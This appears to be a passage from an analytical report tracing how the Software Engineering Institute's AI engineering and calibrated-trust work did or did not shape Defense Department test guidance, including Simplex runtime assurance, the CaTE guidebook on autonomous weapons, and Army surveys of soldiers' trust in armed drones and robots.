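Others had made most of these arguments before the SEI. The guidebook's reference list includes a 2006 paper by Sokolova, Japkowicz and Szpakowicz, "Beyond Accuracy, F-Score and ROC." The test office also quotes a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Department. The board concluded that conventional testing could not cover every input to an autonomous system, and recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation before checking the results in the real world.

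On testing throughout development, the documented borrowing went from the Department to the SEI. The JAIC's test and evaluation team, led by Jane Pinelis, published a post about its work in May 2020. Two years later, Turri and colleagues cited that post to support their argument that teams should consider testing at every stage. They also cited the DIU's guidelines, which two SEI researchers had co-written. Ideas moved in both directions, so it is harder to say who had any one of them first.

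The test office was open about its debts to other research centers. Several do the same kind of work for the government as the SEI:

- The Institute for Defense Analyses runs federally funded research centers for the Department. The test office cites its researcher David Tate on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its purpose. It also cites the institute's work on building instruments into a system, so that testers can tell whether a failure came from bad training data, a faulty algorithm or a poor plan for using it.
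- MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs such centers, wrote a 2023 report on systems engineering for AI testing. The test office names it next to the CDAO's frameworks as an example of guidance in the field.
- Researchers at Virginia Tech supplied a survey of test practices, which the test office cites on metrics, on changes in performance after fielding, and on metamorphic testing. That technique helps when testers don't know the correct output but do know how it should change. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not alter a language model's answer.
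- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Air Force produced a guide to buying AI, which the test office recommends for early contracts.

The phrase "AI engineering" appears in the reference list through a 2022 paper on tools for "responsible AI engineering" by researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, not the SEI. When the test office warns that developers often choose metrics that don't fit the mission, it cites a 2024 RAND report on why AI projects fail, although the SEI had made the same argument in 2022.

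Missing citations don't rule out influence, because SEI ideas could have reached the guidebook in ways it wouldn't necessarily cite. The guidebook names the office's director, Christopher Collins, but no individual writers. The office describes the guidance as consensus-based, so SEI staff could have commented on a draft. Officials could also have picked up SEI ideas in meetings or from colleagues at the CDAO.

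The omission still suggests that the test office's staff did not think testers needed to consult the SEI's AI engineering work, whether or not they had read it themselves. The office belongs to the SEI's sponsor, so they almost certainly knew of the institute. Their guidance covers the subjects of the robust and secure pillar at length and cites more than a hundred works, but its main text does not mention the SEI, MLTE, or the parent office's own center for calibrated trust.

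The guidebook is also only advice. Instruction 5000.61 is binding, and it requires staff to verify that models and their data are technically sound, validate that they suit the intended use, and obtain official approval for that use. But it leaves the details to the military services and other parts of the Department. When the guidebook appeared, none of them had published procedures for machine learning models, so no SEI method could yet have become compulsory under the instruction.

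### The SEI paper that the Department did cite

The exception is in the guidebook's advice on runtime assurance, a way to use a model that performs well on average but occasionally fails badly. Engineers run the model alongside a less capable system that they trust more, and a decision module chooses between the two outputs in real time. For example, a drone might normally follow its machine learning controller but switch to a simpler one when its camera sends images unlike any in the training data.

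For the decision module, the test office cites *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998). The SEI had developed Simplex so that engineers could safely change a control system's software while it was running. Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper, had been working on related problems at the institute for some years. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an earlier SEI report on systems that stay dependable as they evolve.

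With machine learning, the decision module may have to make difficult checks, such as whether an input falls outside the range of the training data or whether a tiny change would produce a very different output. Adding a second system can make the whole safer but also harder to test, because testers have to check more than the model. They must verify that the module detects when the model is unreliable, that it switches in time, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, they also have to consider fatigue, attention and response time.

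The Department's test guidance cites a specific SEI idea, Simplex. The idea may not have come directly from the SEI, because the test office takes its definition of runtime assurance from aerospace papers published in 2017 and 2020. Simplex had also had 27 years to spread, while the SEI's paper on accuracy had had only three. But the test office cited plenty of work from 2022 to 2024, including reports from other research centers, so lack of time only partly explains the difference.

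## What did the center for calibrated trust produce?

The SEI's sponsor put it in charge of the work on trust, so the SEI didn't have to wait for a test office to cite it. In August 2023, Kimberly Sablon, the research and engineering office's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, described the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) as a pilot with about $20 million and partners inside and outside the Department, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*.

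The Department had no established standard for measuring whether people trust an AI system as much as they should. Sablon wanted developers, testers and buyers to agree on methods for measuring this and for producing evidence that a system works, so that companies could build to the same standards. She called the pilot a way to "operationalize responsible AI." She also wanted degree or certification programs in AI testing. The need looked likely to grow because, a day earlier, Deputy Secretary Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems, such as drones, within two years.

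In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, SEI director Paul Nielsen said that the institute's work to define AI engineering made it "uniquely positioned to support this effort." The Department may have had other reasons, and the SEI was an easy choice for an office that already sponsored it. But the university also announced that SEI researchers would lead an effort to standardize AI engineering practices, so the Department was paying for work that the SEI regarded as AI engineering.

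The university promised that CaTE would work with every branch of the military, but didn't name any laboratories. One participant was the Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, which studied soldiers' trust in armed robots and drones.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is a state of the person using it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that testers can measure trustworthiness more objectively than trust. A trustworthy system performs well, stays safe and secure, and reports problems it can't handle. People can understand it and take control when something goes wrong. Trust also depends on an operator's experience, training and personality, so two soldiers may trust the same drone to very different degrees.

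John Lee and Katrina See coined the term "trust calibration" for the match between the two, according to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). Their paper appeared in 2004, almost two decades before CaTE.

Imagine a system that labels vehicles, with an operator who accepts or rejects each label. The system is right in 80 of 100 cases. The first operator accepts 76 of the right labels and 16 of the wrong ones, so 16 errors pass. A better calibrated operator accepts 72 right labels and only 4 wrong ones. If a correct decision means accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one, the results are:

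| Operator | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| First operator | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 labels at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Better calibrated operator | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The first operator makes no more correct decisions than someone who accepts everything. The operator in the third row accepts 80 percent of the labels from a system that is right 80 percent of the time and still lets 16 errors through, so trusting a system the right amount on average isn't enough. Calibrated trust means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it isn't. Operators therefore need some clue about which labels are wrong, such as bad weather or a low confidence score from the model. The score helps only if it is accurate, and Eric Heim's project at the SEI studied the accuracy of such scores.

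Compared with the first operator, the better calibrated one rejects twelve more wrong labels but also four more right ones. This is worthwhile unless rejecting a right label does more than three times as much harm as accepting a wrong one, as it might if the system were warning of incoming missiles.

The system is equally trustworthy in all four rows. If engineers improved it until it was right in 90 cases, an operator who then stopped checking might still let through more errors than the careful operator did with the worse system. Testers therefore have to measure the operator and the system together.

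The example also assumes that a person approves every output. The test office distinguishes this from two other arrangements, one in which a person watches and steps in when necessary and one in which the system acts without oversight. Without oversight, nobody can reject individual bad decisions, so calibrated trust mostly means knowing when and where to use the system.

### The guidebook on autonomous weapons

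In April 2025 the SEI published CaTE's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) lists its authors as Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice. Mellinger had co-written the SEI's 2019 pamphlet on AI engineering. This links AI engineering to CaTE more firmly than Nielsen's remark does, because one of the people who first set out the SEI's practices also worked on applying them to weapons.

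The guidebook is for people who develop and test these weapons, and its recommendations also cover verification and validation. The Department of Defense defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a written requirement, and validation as assessing whether it meets the military's actual need under the most realistic conditions possible. A drone could meet a requirement to recognize 95 percent of tanks in a set of test images and still fail validation, perhaps because its operators can't tell when it has mistaken a bus for a tank.

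The recommendations emphasize both system trustworthiness and operator trust, which require separate evidence. According to David Tate's 2021 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), to establish trustworthiness a program has to argue from evidence that the system is likely enough to do what it should and avoid what it shouldn't, given how people will work with it. Tate adds that the right evidence depends on whose trust matters. A commander deciding whether to send a weapon on a mission needs to know where it fails, while the operator also needs to recognize a failure as it happens.

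*Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) presents a checklist that a program can use to start work on trustworthiness before it has anything to test. The checklist covers the detailed requirements that program offices write for AI components, and assesses how rigorous they are and how they will make the system more trustworthy. Operator trust can't be assessed this early, because someone has to record when operators accept or override the system and whether the system was right each time.

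CaTE's guidebook also covers ethics, and it draws on emerging practices, metrics and tools. Sablon had wanted standards that companies could follow, but the guidebook only makes recommendations. Weapons programs don't have to follow them, though a program could use the guidebook to prepare evidence for the senior-level review that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons.

The guidebook's subject is more notable than its legal standing. In CaTE, the SEI worked on weapons that can select and attack targets, for which a method of measuring trust matters most. It had excluded very high-risk uses of AI from its earlier harm assessment task for the CDAO. The guidebook also has two companion guides. One has almost the same title as the CDAO's 2024 test framework on users, so CaTE was apparently building on the Department's guidance, as SEI researchers had done in their 2022 paper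 on testing.

### The Army's trust research

The Armaments Center's task was to develop ways to measure soldiers' trust in armed autonomous systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with the armed robots and drones expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
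| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems in use, handled the equipment and heard why some had failed |
| Simulation | 26 | Fought with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried out vendors' systems in mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI mission-planning tools in platoon exercises |
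| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with the armed robot (6) |

The researchers gave soldiers trust questionnaires at every event, often several times. In the force-on-force exercise, for example, a platoon answered before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the larger company missions. The repeated questionnaires let the researchers track how trust changes as soldiers learn what a weapon can do.

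Researchers also spent a month with the troops. They attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, clipped cameras to operators' uniforms and filmed the missions. In the simulation they measured how well soldiers performed and how much they relied on the weapons.

Validated questionnaires about trust in automation already existed, but researchers had developed them mostly with civilians or young military personnel with little operational experience. The Army team wanted questions about battle, so it took advice from a major and a sergeant first class, whom it reached through West Point, and asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy." The questions covered staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answered on a five-point scale, as true or false, or in a few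 words.

The new survey didn't work well. The team ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found four groups. The first three concerned whether the device works and follows the mission plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it contained positive questions about trust that counted in the negative direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, a small sample for this method, so even the first three groups could look different in a larger one.

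Equipment also failed. For the live fire, the team split the drone users into three groups that saw the drone succeed at different rates. This design was promising because well-calibrated trust should fall when the drone fails more often. But the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers could adjust the sights and complete a round of practice.

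The team published no trust scores, no figures on reliance and no comparison of the three drone groups. It was still processing the recordings and said future CaTE funding would support a full interpretation of the data. So far its main results are a large archive and the finding that the survey needs more work.

### From the laboratory to the field

A questionnaire can show that soldiers trust a drone less after watching it crash, but not whether their trust fell too far, because that depends on how often the drone works. To judge calibration, researchers need to compare what soldiers do with what the system gets right.

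This is easiest to do in a simulation, where researchers know which targets are real, can make the system fail on purpose and can see whether soldiers notice. They could test whether a new display or training course helps soldiers catch more errors. But nobody in a simulation risks being shot or killing a friend by mistake, and these dangers could make soldiers either more cautious or quicker to accept the machine's suggestions. An effect found in simulation may go in the same direction in combat, but the exact share of errors that soldiers let through will probably differ.

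Exercises add darkness, fatigue and confusion, but even these used simulated munitions, and the live-fire targets didn't move. The Army team sensibly connected the settings by building the simulation with terrain and scenarios from the tabletop wargame and difficulties and errors from the live exercise. Researchers could then check whether soldiers rely on a weapon in the simulation as they do in the field. If their reliance differs widely, a good result in the simulation would be weak evidence for fielding the weapon.

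### Who has used CaTE's work?

The clearest case of a Department laboratory citing the SEI's AI work is a CaTE paper by Mezzacappa and colleagues, which includes Carol Smith's 2019 paper on designing trustworthy AI in a list of publications about trust. They don't describe using her framework, or any other SEI method, in their experiments. The SEI coordinated the center, but the Army team seems to have designed its own research.

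There is less to find outside the center. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI included calibrated trust among the areas developmental testers should examine to avoid costly rework later. It appeared two months before CaTE's guidebook, so it couldn't have cited it. The reference list in the department's guidebook includes other sources on the subject, among them reviews of automation bias and of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

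The test office's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is a better test of CaTE's influence, because it covers weapons that may use lethal force and has a section on trust. Its reference list includes a Department guidebook from June 2025, so the staff were still adding sources after CaTE's guidebook came out in April. They cited a 2022 toolkit for measuring trust in teams of people and autonomous systems and the research and engineering office's roadmap for trusted AI, but no CaTE publication.

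They also wrote that the Department's models and measures for such teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature." CaTE had been working on the problem for two years by then. The staff may not have known about CaTE's guidebook, or may have thought it too new to recommend. Either way, the SEI's sponsor published guidance on the same kind of system without referring testers to the SEI's work.

The Department's use of the phrase "calibrated trust" is not evidence of CaTE's influence either. The Defense Science Board had raised concerns by 2012 about soldiers' trust in autonomous systems, and the Department made warfighter trust part of its responsible AI strategy a year before CaTE began.

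In 2023 Sablon expected to carry the CaTE pilot through the 2024 fiscal year and hoped for money in the 2025 budget. She also saw an opportunity for the CDAO to take the work further. It is unclear whether the 2025 money arrived, whether the CDAO took up the work, whether CaTE is still active in 2026, or whether any weapons program has used its guidebook. Its best-documented user is the Army laboratory that was part of the project, and that laboratory's survey was not ready for others to adopt.
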